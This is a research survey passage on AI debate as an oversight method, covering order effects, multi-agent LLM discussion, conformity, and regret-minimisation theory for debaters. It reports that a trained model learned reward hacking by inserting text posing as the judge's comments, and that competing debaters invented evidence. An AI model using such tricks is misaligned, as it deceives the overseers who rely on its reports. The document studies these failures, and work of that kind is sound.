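Kenton and colleagues also directly compared simultaneous and sequential turns and found no significant difference in accuracy. They concluded that the second speaker's chance to make an unanswered rebuttal was unimportant, but accuracy alone can't establish this. Suppose the honest side wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If it speaks second half the time, it wins 70% overall. If it also won 70% of simultaneous debates, the two formats would be equally accurate even though speaking second helps.

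Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested directly for the advantage of speaking second. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions in both simultaneous and sequential formats, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias led to more mistakes. Speaking last may also matter more when the judge has no facts to rely on.

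The order of answers can also matter without a judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Claude and GPT agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but 40% when GPT answered first.

An experiment with people suggests the opposite. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Two language models took turns, speaking three times each. They had to stick to the facts of the story but could interpret them as they liked. The judges chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

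The experiment used only four mystery stories, so the apparently large advantage of speaking first is uncertain. The truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. If the first two were easier to solve, speaking order might explain little of the difference.

Most of these debates also included rhetoric, which shifted verdicts by about nine percentage points towards the side that used it. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. This is encouraging for a theory that relies on evidence nobody can fake, but it doesn't prove that attending to evidence made judges more accurate. Careful judges may have been more likely both to mention the evidence and to decide correctly.

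Simultaneous turns can't remove every effect of order, because the judge still has to read one argument before the other. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that the three small open models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect.

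Presenting every debate in both orders keeps the speaking order from favoring either side overall. Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the order at random works nearly as well and takes half as much computation. Neither method makes the judge better at telling who is right. Llama and Gemma still lost accuracy on average, mainly because of debates where the true side came second.

### When debaters can stay silent

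The debaters in these experiments had to argue, but those in *Rules of Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2008) could stay silent. The study compared simultaneous debate with an open-ended debate in which speakers took turns. The researchers put 165 laboratory participants, mostly students, in groups of two speakers and a listener.

The listener's number was either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and nobody in the group knew which. One speaker's number was 0 and the other's was 10. At the end, the listener chose a whole number from 0 to 10, and each person earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between that choice and their own number. The listener therefore wanted to learn their own number, while each speaker wanted the choice to be close to theirs.

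A speaker could send their own number or an empty message. If the number matched the listener's, the listener saw it and knew what to choose. Otherwise, the listener learned only that someone had sent a message that didn't match. Such a message represents an argument the listener finds unconvincing. In half of the session designs, the listener also knew who had sent it and could work out the right number from that.

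A listener who didn't know who had sent a failed message learned nothing from it about their number. The table shows a speaker's expected earnings in that case, assuming the listener chose as well as possible.

| | The other speaker stays silent | The other speaker argues |
|---|---|---|
| **Argue** | 87.5 | 50 |
| **Stay silent** | 75 | 37.5 |

In a simultaneous debate, each speaker does better by arguing, whatever the other does. Both should therefore argue and earn 50, although they would earn 75 if both kept quiet. When both argue, the listener learns the right number and earns 100, compared with 75 when both keep quiet.

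If the speakers take turns and can always reply, arguing first only provokes the other speaker to argue too. Each then gets 50 instead of the 75 they would get if both stayed silent, so neither should argue and the listener should learn nothing. When the listener knows who sent a failed message, even a speaker who argues alone can expect only 50, so silence is better in both formats. Dickson and colleagues observed behaviour broadly in line with these predictions.

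Unlike the experiments with free text, this one doesn't let speakers send false messages. But the speakers don't know which argument will persuade the listener, and no announced rule punishes silence, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's rules do.

The debate also isn't a zero-sum game. An uninformed listener chooses 5, and each speaker loses 25 tokens. If the listener is informed, each speaker loses 50 on average. Both speakers therefore prefer the compromise to the listener learning the truth. If the listener had to choose either 0 or 10, no compromise would be possible.

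## Many language models answering at once

In much of the research on debate between language models, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The models then vote or continue until they all agree, with no judge to persuade. Researchers call this *multi-agent debate*, where an agent is a language model that works under its own instructions.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes models working on a joint answer from debate for oversight, in which a judge uses competing arguments to check answers it may be unable to work out alone. Models working on a joint answer usually have no side to defend and aren't penalized for changing their answers, so the theory for many opposed debaters doesn't apply to them.

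*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 papers describing 151 systems, using searches that ended in July 2025. In 53.6% of the systems, the models had no assigned character, expertise or position. The group decided together in 52.3% of the systems, and a judge decided in 39.1%. Among the 97 systems that clearly defined how to settle on an answer, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required everyone to agree.

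### One round, step by step

The instructions in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) are a typical example of a simultaneous discussion:

1. Each model gets the question alone and writes down its reasoning and its answer.
2. Each model then gets the question again, along with its own answer and what all the others wrote.
3. It looks for errors in the others' reasoning and gives a new answer. The instructions tell it to change only for a concrete logical reason, and not because the others disagree.
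4. It reports whether it changed its answer and why.

The models repeat the last three steps once, working from the previous round's answers. In this system, another model, which is not given the right answer, compares the two camps' reasoning to help decide when a minority should overturn the majority.

Motger and colleagues set out the main alternatives using ChatEval, a system in which three models called Alice, Bob and Carol jointly evaluate texts.

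| Schedule | What Carol sees before answering in round 2 |
|---|---|
| One by one | All the answers from round 1, and Alice's and Bob's answers from round 2 |
| At once | All the answers from round 1 |
| At once with a summariser | A summary of round 1 written by a fourth model |

The summariser reduces how much each model has to read. Without it, if ten models each write 300 words, every model has 3,000 more words to read after each round. But a summary can leave out a detail that would have changed a model's answer.

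Of the 151 systems, 47.0% had the models answer simultaneously, 42.4% had them answer in turn, and 8.0% mixed the two. According to Motger and colleagues, the first answers can anchor later ones when models take turns. Answering simultaneously reduces this bias and lets the models run in parallel, but the answers may conflict or repeat each other and then have to be reconciled. Few of the studies in which models took turns controlled the order of speakers, so it is often hard to tell how much the order contributed to their results.

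### The same dilemmas under two schedules

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* compared the two schedules directly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the 1,000 everyday dilemmas that had most divided a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They had up to four rounds to agree.

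When two models answered simultaneously, they differed greatly in how often they abandoned their first verdict.

| Pair | Changed their first verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT was the most easily swayed of the three models when they took turns, although it does not seem to be swayed here. For each model that had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that the next model would give that verdict too were an estimated 9.2 times higher if it was GPT and 5.2 times higher if it was Gemini, but hardly higher if it was Claude. If GPT would otherwise have an even chance of choosing a verdict, one other model choosing it first would raise that chance to about 90%.

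In the first round, Claude and GPT agreed on 66.1% of the dilemmas when neither was shown the other's answer. They agreed more often when Claude answered first and less often when GPT did, so Claude seems to have disagreed more when it was shown GPT's answer.

Speaking order also affected the final verdicts when all three models took part. GPT steered the verdict towards clearing the writer in over 70% of the dilemmas when it spoke first and Claude spoke third, but not when Claude spoke second.

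These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show which schedule leads to fewer mistakes. The researchers ran each debate once, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, how firmly a model held its position under one schedule was a poor guide to its behaviour under the other, which is a reason to test AI debaters under the schedule they will use.

### Order effects without turns

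Models that answer simultaneously still have to read each other's answers in some order. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that the answers listed last have the most influence. Ten copies of a model answered a question, read all the answers and revised their own. The researchers compared the usual fixed order with one that put the correct answers last.

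| Model | Task | Usual order | Correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Logic puzzles | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logic puzzles | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logic puzzles | 41.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% |

Nobody can use this order in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the answer with the most support last, which raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by 8.8 points for the smallest model and by two points for GPT-4o mini. This presumably helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

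Another test listed 40 answers on one side of a question and added opposing answers at the end. Twenty opposing answers were enough to change half the results, although the other side had twice as many. The test used only three questions, so the exact number is unreliable.

A judge who reads two opposed arguments faces the same problem. The order bias favoured the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, but the three small open models that judged debates in their 2026 study favoured whichever argument came first.

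### More models, but not many more opinions

Adding models usually improves accuracy a little. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), going from two models to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on a set of mathematics problems, and from 66.6% to 70.2% on problems with pictures. When Zhang and colleagues went from three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to ten, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 70.4% on logic puzzles and from 59.2% to 64.8% on geometric shapes.

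Extra rounds help less. They added little in *M3MAD-Bench*, and in *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy gradually fell with more rounds. Adding models can also make results worse. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) tested groups of three to ten, and one of the three models it used got worse as the group grew, because it wrote so much that its reasoning broke down.

A larger group can do better just because it casts more votes, even if no model learns from the discussion. To check for this, researchers can compare discussion with *self-consistency*, in which one model answers the same question many times independently and the most common answer becomes the final one. On Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, discussion scored 70.4% against 60.2% for self-consistency with Qwen2.5-7B, but 76.0% against 86.8% with the distilled DeepSeek model.

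*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering. Five agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and a majority vote was right 76.22% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, the agents then either reconsidered alone or read the others' full reasoning. Both methods raised the majority's accuracy to 77.35% across all the questions. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion made 107 wrong majority answers right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more text.

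Discussion did make individual agents more accurate. On the 1,040 questions where they had disagreed, their average accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they read each other's reasoning. This makes a vote more accurate only if it changes which answer has the most support.

Discussion can also undermine the vote by making everyone's mistakes alike. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, it is right only 70% of the time. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this with a standard formula for how many independent voters three models are worth:

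*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between one model being right and another being right. The three models count as three voters if *ρ* is 0 and as one voter if *ρ* is 1.

One study tested three small models, using three copies of one model at a time. After 12 rounds of simultaneous discussion, the three copies together were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had first disagreed. Copies that spent the same number of rounds thinking alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. After three rounds, discussion improved on the first vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. But it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than thinking alone.

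Batra and colleagues also made models choose an option immediately after reading the others' answers, before writing any reasoning. When a model went on to change its answer, this immediate choice already matched the new answer in 48.5% to 65.4% of cases. When models changed their answers after thinking alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. Much of the reasoning that models write during a discussion may therefore justify a choice they have already made.

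But the others' reasoning without the final answer influenced one of the models about twice as much as the answer without the reasoning, so the models weren't simply copying.

Opposed debaters can't lose their independence like this, since each has to defend its own side to the end. The danger is greater for a panel of judges who discuss the debate before voting. A judge who treats agreement between AI systems as confirmation should also check whether the systems have read each other's answers.

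How a group settles on its answer matters too. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, had three, five or seven models speak in turn, and applied several decision rules to the same discussions. With five models, waiting for everyone to agree often worked best on questions with four possible answers. With seven models and ten possible answers, stopping once opinions were concentrated enough and taking the most popular answer usually worked better. On questions about legal contracts, a single model beat a group of three. GPT-5 mini scored 83.4% alone and at most 80.6% in a group.

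Bilgin and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini as a judge that scored the quality of each argument. This helped groups of weaker models most, but the judge was stronger than those models and may have recognised the right answer from its own knowledge. Debate used for oversight has to work when the judge knows less than the debaters.

### When models have sides

In the study of moral dilemmas, models told to prioritize convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often. Models told to value agreement as much as being right changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often, apparently because they moved to different verdicts.

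A model can also argue fiercely without changing its answer. Qian had groups of two or three newer models, including GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions in turn. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in more than 92% of cases, a model's last answer matched its first.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for two models to check whether another model's work contained an error. In the competitive format, the models argued for opposite verdicts before a judge. In the consensus format, they tried to agree. In the collaborative format, each tried to supply evidence the other had missed and conceded the other's good points, and a judge then decided. The judge was the same model as the first debater.

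They scored each format by F2, which combines the share of faulty work the judge catches with the share of its error reports that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. In all six line-ups, the competitive format scored 2 to 57 points lower than the better of the two models did alone. The drop was largest when GPT-4o mini was both judge and first debater and DeepSeek-R1 was its opponent. The table shows this line-up's results for checking mathematics problems written by GPT-4. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

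| | Faulty problems caught | Error reports that were correct | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 98% | 66% | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 85% | 83% | 84.7 |
| Competitive | 34% | 88% | 39.3 |
| Consensus | 95% | 74% | 90.2 |
| Collaborative | 97% | 72% | 90.5 |

After a competitive debate, the judge missed about two thirds of the faulty problems, but when it did report an error, it was right more often than either model alone. One debater always had to argue that the work was sound, and the judge believed it too often. F2 makes the decline look larger because it weights missed errors more heavily than false alarms. F2 fell from 89 for GPT-4o mini alone to 39 after the debate, while F1, which weights the two equally, fell from 79 to 50.

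The collaborative format helped when the two models were about equally good. Over ten runs, it averaged 2.1 to 2.6 points higher on three tasks than the better model alone. GPT-4o mini scored 79.4 with a much weaker partner and 81.0 alone.

Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain why the competitive format failed. If debaters can say anything and care only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages don't depend on the truth and the judge ignores them. So competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the competing models often invented evidence and sounded overconfident.

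But this result is better evidence against unchecked arguments than against opposed sides, because it depends on letting debaters say anything. That freedom would also make debate useless in the case with five aspects. When the facts limit what each side can show, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a listener who ignored the arguments would lose information.

The theory may also overstate the benefit of collaboration, because it assumes that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge. Developers can instruct models to do this, but training a model to win gives it a different objective. The collaborative format also differed from the competitive one in checking quotations against the text and skipping the debate when the two models already agreed. Skipping those debates improved the competitive format too, but it still did worse than the collaborative one.

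Most systems that assign positions have only two sides, such as prosecution and defence. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024) describes a format that can handle more. Each model defends a preset answer against a critic, and a separate judge reads all the exchanges and chooses an answer. This worked better than showing the judge only the models' opening arguments, or a transcript of three rounds of ordinary discussion. Because each defender argues with the critic rather than with its rivals, the format is closer to a series of two-sided debates than to a contest between many debaters. Each additional answer also gives the judge another exchange to read.

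## Learning to argue when both sides move at once

The error of a persuasion rule is calculated for debaters who already argue as well as they can, but real debaters have to learn to argue well, usually against an opponent who is also learning.

A simultaneous debate can be represented as a table with a row for everything side 1 might show, a column for everything side 2 might show, and a winner in each cell. When language models debate, any text is a possible move. Elad Hazan's *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (2023) suggests that there might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves. Nobody could write out a table that large, yet the best way to play may still be a mixed strategy.

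### Regret in a two-by-two debate

A debater's *regret* is the number of extra rounds they would have won by showing the same argument every time, if they had picked the best one and the opponent had made the same moves. Let *u*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if argument *i* beats *j* and 0 otherwise. If side 1 shows *i*<sub>*t*</sub> in round *t* and side 2 shows *j*<sub>*t*</sub>, side 1's regret is:

regret = max<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*k*, *j*<sub>*t*</sub>) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *u*(*i*<sub>*t*</sub>, *j*<sub>*t*</sub>)

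Suppose again that A beats C but loses to D, and B beats D but loses to C. After 100 rounds, side 2 has shown C 60 times and D 40 times, and side 1 has won 30 rounds. Side 1 would have won 60 by always showing A, so its regret is 30.

In their lecture slides *Game Theory*, Nebel and Mattmüller describe a simple way to learn from this, called *regret matching*. Side 1 would have won 30 more rounds with A and 10 more with B, so in the next round it shows A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

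Whatever side 2 does in 100 rounds, side 1 would win at least 50 of them by playing either A every time or B every time. If side 1's regret is 5, it has won at least 45. The same reasoning applies to side 2, so if both have a regret of 5, side 1 has won between 45 and 55 rounds. With good learning methods, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. If each side's regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, side 1 has won between 49% and 51% of them. As the number of rounds grows, side 1's average result approaches 1/2, the value of the game.

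The same argument works for larger tables. Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), uses it to prove von Neumann's theorem that these games have a value.

The listener mainly needs the right side to learn. If the right side's regret averages 3% of rounds, it wins at most three percentage points less often than its value, however the other side argues. The listener's error rate is therefore at most three points higher than it would be with perfect debaters. But learning can't make up for a bad rule, because the wrong side can also learn to exploit it.

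### Good averages, predictable debaters

Debaters can have low regret without either having settled on a good mixed strategy. Suppose each side shows whatever would have won the previous round. Starting from A against C, they move to A against D, then B against D, then B against C, and then start again. Over a full cycle, neither side has any regret, because each wins half the time and shows each of its two arguments equally often. But anyone who knew the pattern could beat either of them every time.

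Standard learning methods have a similar weakness. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) explains that they are known to approach a solution only on average, although some newer variants do settle on one. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses a common method that makes successful moves more likely. With this method, players in games like the one with A, B, C and D end up close to making a definite choice each round instead of tossing a coin. This is a problem for developers who train a debater and keep only the latest version.

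In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles when they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both debaters, Alice and Bob, and a weaker model judged. Alice solved the problem, then Bob read her solution and argued that it was wrong, so the moves were not simultaneous.

They tested versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice about 40% of the way through, with no clear cycle afterwards. To keep training stable, they had made each update to the model a quarter of its usual size.

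When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as she learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and held up much better. But when Bob could write as much as he liked, his long critiques swayed the judge, so he won almost every debate and the verdicts no longer rewarded the truth.

### Too many arguments to compare

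Regret matching keeps a score for every argument, which is impossible when there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, including Hazan, 2023) proposes a way round this. It assumes that a debater can consult an *oracle*, which returns the argument that would have done best against everything the opponent has shown so far. An AI model might serve as the oracle.

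An exact oracle isn't enough. If side 1 always follows the oracle's advice, an opponent who keeps the same records can predict each move and win every round, even though side 1 would have won at least half of them by playing either A or B alone.

The remedy is to add a random bonus to each argument's score before the oracle picks the highest. For two arguments, A and B, and 10,000 rounds, the recommended bonuses average about 120 wins. If A would have won four more rounds than B so far, side 1 still shows B 48% of the time. That share falls to 22% when A leads by 100 rounds, and to under 1% when A leads by 500.

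Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala analysed this method in 2005. After *T* rounds with *N* possible arguments, expected regret is at most proportional to √(*T* ln *N*). The table shows how many rounds are needed to bring average regret down to 5%, ignoring the constant factor.

| What the debater chooses between | *N* | ln *N* | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arguments | 2 | 0.7 | 277 |
| Plans for the debate with five aspects | 310 billion | 26 | 10,600 |
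| Texts in a language-model debate | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 277,000 |

A plan in the second row specifies which aspect side 1 will show in each of the 32 states. There are far more texts than plans, but the texts take only about 26 times as many rounds.

Chen and colleagues' own method also limits *internal regret*, the number of extra rounds a debater would have won by replacing one argument with another every time they used it. If all debaters keep this low, their behaviour approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, where no debater would gain by switching arguments, even knowing which one they were about to use. In a two-sided zero-sum debate, limiting ordinary regret is enough. Limiting internal regret could matter with several rivals, or when both speakers would accept a compromise, as in Dickson and colleagues' experiment.

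The new method also needs far more oracle calls. Kalai and Vempala's method makes one call per round, while the new one would need several million per round in a debate lasting 277,000 rounds. Hazan called it "not yet practical" in his talk. For both methods, each call counts as a single step, however hard it is to find the best argument. A language model can suggest a plausible argument, but nobody can check that it is the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arguments.

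Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. It used 100 questions about texts that only the debaters could read. The debaters took turns for up to five rounds and saw the judge's current probabilities after each round. In some debates, the researchers randomly altered these probabilities, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or both.

Doing both raised the share of right answers (*p* = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because the experiment compared three noisy versions with the original. It also does not test the theory, because the models learned nothing from one debate to the next. Lower regret would also help the debater with the wrong answer.

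### A few good arguments among many

Most possible texts are nonsense. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) studied how a debater could use this. They assume that an unknown set of *r* good arguments always scores higher than the rest, whatever the opponent says. In the early rounds, the debater asks the oracle for the best replies and lists them. These are all good arguments, since any good argument would have scored higher than a bad one. The debater then has to compare only the arguments on the list.

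Buzaglo and colleagues use this to limit *swap regret*, which allows a separate replacement for each argument. Their limit is proportional to √(*Tr*³ log *r*), so it doesn't depend on how many nonsense arguments are possible. With ten good arguments and a million rounds, the limit is about 5% of rounds, ignoring constant factors. Chen and colleagues' limit for a similar game is about 26%, plus an amount that depends on how well bad arguments can score and doesn't shrink over more rounds. Buzaglo and colleagues' newer method also keeps ordinary regret low when there is no special set of good arguments.

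The proof has a gap. The debater stops adding arguments to its list after about log *T* rounds, which is at most about 20 rounds out of a million. If the opponent later changes how it argues, the best reply may be an argument that isn't on the list. Letting the debater add arguments for longer would probably fix this.

A more basic problem is that the assumption can't hold for both sides of a zero-sum debate if each has some bad arguments. Suppose the judge always scores side 1 at least 60 when it argues well and less than 60 when it argues badly. For the assumption to hold for side 2 as well, there must be a limit that side 1's score always exceeds when side 2 argues badly and never exceeds when side 2 argues well. When both argue well, side 1 gets at least 60, so the limit must be at least 60. But when both argue badly, side 1 must get less than 60 and more than the limit, which is impossible.

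The assumption makes more sense if the judge penalises each side separately for nonsense, much as Kenton and colleagues penalised overly long critiques. The debate is then no longer strictly zero-sum. Buzaglo and colleagues say their assumption may be too restrictive in some settings, and they have not yet tried the method on language models.

### Debaters who don't know the judge's standard

In both models, the debaters play the same game repeatedly, and the oracle knows how well every argument would have done. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to work out what convinces the judge. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question, then takes turns arguing with a Responder who disputes the answer. The judge applies a fixed standard, but the debaters know only a set of standards that includes it. The right answer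 is the one the Proposer could defend against every reply.

The debaters see the judge's verdict but not the right answer, and the two can differ because a Proposer may defend a right answer badly. Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever the Proposer's answer is wrong.

They also adjust the definition of regret. The Proposer's regret is the number of rounds the Proposer loses. The Responder's regret is the number of rounds the Responder loses, excluding those where the Proposer gave the right answer and an unbeatable defence. Suppose the Proposer does this in 70 of 100 rounds, and the Responder loses 80 rounds altogether. The Responder's regret is then 10 and the Proposer's is 20. None of the 70 rounds contains a mistake, so there are at most 30 mistakes, which is the sum of the two regrets.

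Trying to limit losses works less well than minimising regret. A Responder who prepares for the worst case has no reason to try, since the Proposer might have an unbeatable defence every time. In one example, this leads to mistakes in at least a quarter of rounds on average, while debaters who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes in total in expectation.

Even debaters who minimise regret can fail to learn. In another example, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters argue. The debaters know that the answer to every other question is no. But on those questions, the Proposer is sure to win only by choosing the right one of two arguments, and the right one differs from question to question. Otherwise the judge agrees with the Responder.

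Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, the first time they see the special question. For opposed debaters, the worst case is a series of new ordinary questions, where the Proposer has to guess the right argument and loses half the time. No Proposer can guarantee a regret below half the number of rounds. A Proposer who always answers the special question at random can guarantee a regret of half the rounds, but will keep being wrong half the time if that question comes up every round.

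But a Proposer who remembered the judge's verdict on the special question would have the same guarantee and make at most one mistake. So the example shows that minimising worst-case regret is too weak a goal, not that opposed debaters can't learn. The example works equally well if the debaters choose their arguments simultaneously, because the Responder needs to know only the Proposer's answer.

### When the judge makes mistakes

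Lechner and colleagues also studied how much a few wrong verdicts can harm cooperating debaters. Let *d* be the smallest number of mistakes the debaters can guarantee with a faultless judge. The researchers prove that *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*.

Suppose the same question keeps coming up. If the answer is no, the judge always says no. If the answer is yes, the judge says yes only when someone uses the one key argument out of 40. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to test them all. If they alternate between yes and no during those rounds, they make ten mistakes.

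Now suppose the judge wrongly says no the first five times someone uses the key argument. The debaters then have to test every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and leads to about 60 mistakes. Learners who were shown the answers, a few of them false, would in the long run make only about one mistake per false answer.

The wrong verdicts do so much harm here because they come exactly when the debaters find the key. If the judge made random errors in 1% of rounds, the key would nearly always work the first time. A judge biased against a particular argument would do much more harm. Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep the average number of mistakes to 16*dk* or fewer.

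These results should also apply to simultaneous debates, because cooperating debaters can plan both arguments before either speaks. But the results depend on both debaters aiming for the right answer, which developers can't assume when they use debate to catch dishonest models.

The limit on opposed debaters' mistakes is less useful when they argue at the same time. Under the circular rule for five aspects, side 1 has no unbeatable argument if it holds aspects 1, 2 and 4. Every round then adds to at least one debater's regret, so the limit allows a mistake in every round. Lechner and colleagues don't show whether opposed debaters could learn the right mixed strategy while also learning the judge's standard.

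### When both debaters give the same answer

If the debaters choose their own answers, two copies of one model may choose the same one. The judge then has nothing to decide, and neither copy learns from the result. Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2020), raised this problem in the online discussion *How should AI debate be judged?*. It can happen late in training, when both copies have learned the right answer, or early on, when they share misconceptions.

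Suppose there are two possible answers, and each copy independently gives the right one with probability *q*. They disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% when *q* is 50% but only about 2% when *q* is either 99% or 1%. So frequent agreement doesn't show that training has succeeded.

If the second debater must choose a different answer after seeing the first debater's, the first will usually have taken the right answer once the debaters are good. The judge may then start trusting whoever answers first and stop checking the debaters' arguments.

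Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested discarding identical answers and asking again. If that wasted too many attempts, developers could pick more cases where the copies disagree and give each one less weight in training. They could also reward variety at first and gradually withdraw the reward. Demski worried that the copies might learn to ignore any added randomness, but agreed that some version of these ideas would probably work.

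Vojtěch Kovařík preferred to let the copies answer simultaneously and count identical answers as a draw. He thought this might eventually lead to better behaviour, even though draws teach the debaters little. Vanessa Kosoy suggested assigning one copy to argue for yes and the other for no. This removes the problem because the debaters no longer choose their answers, and it matches the fixed sides in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, but someone must write down the possible answers beforehand. Kenton and colleagues avoided that by having only Alice answer, although Bob then had to wait for her solution before criticising it.
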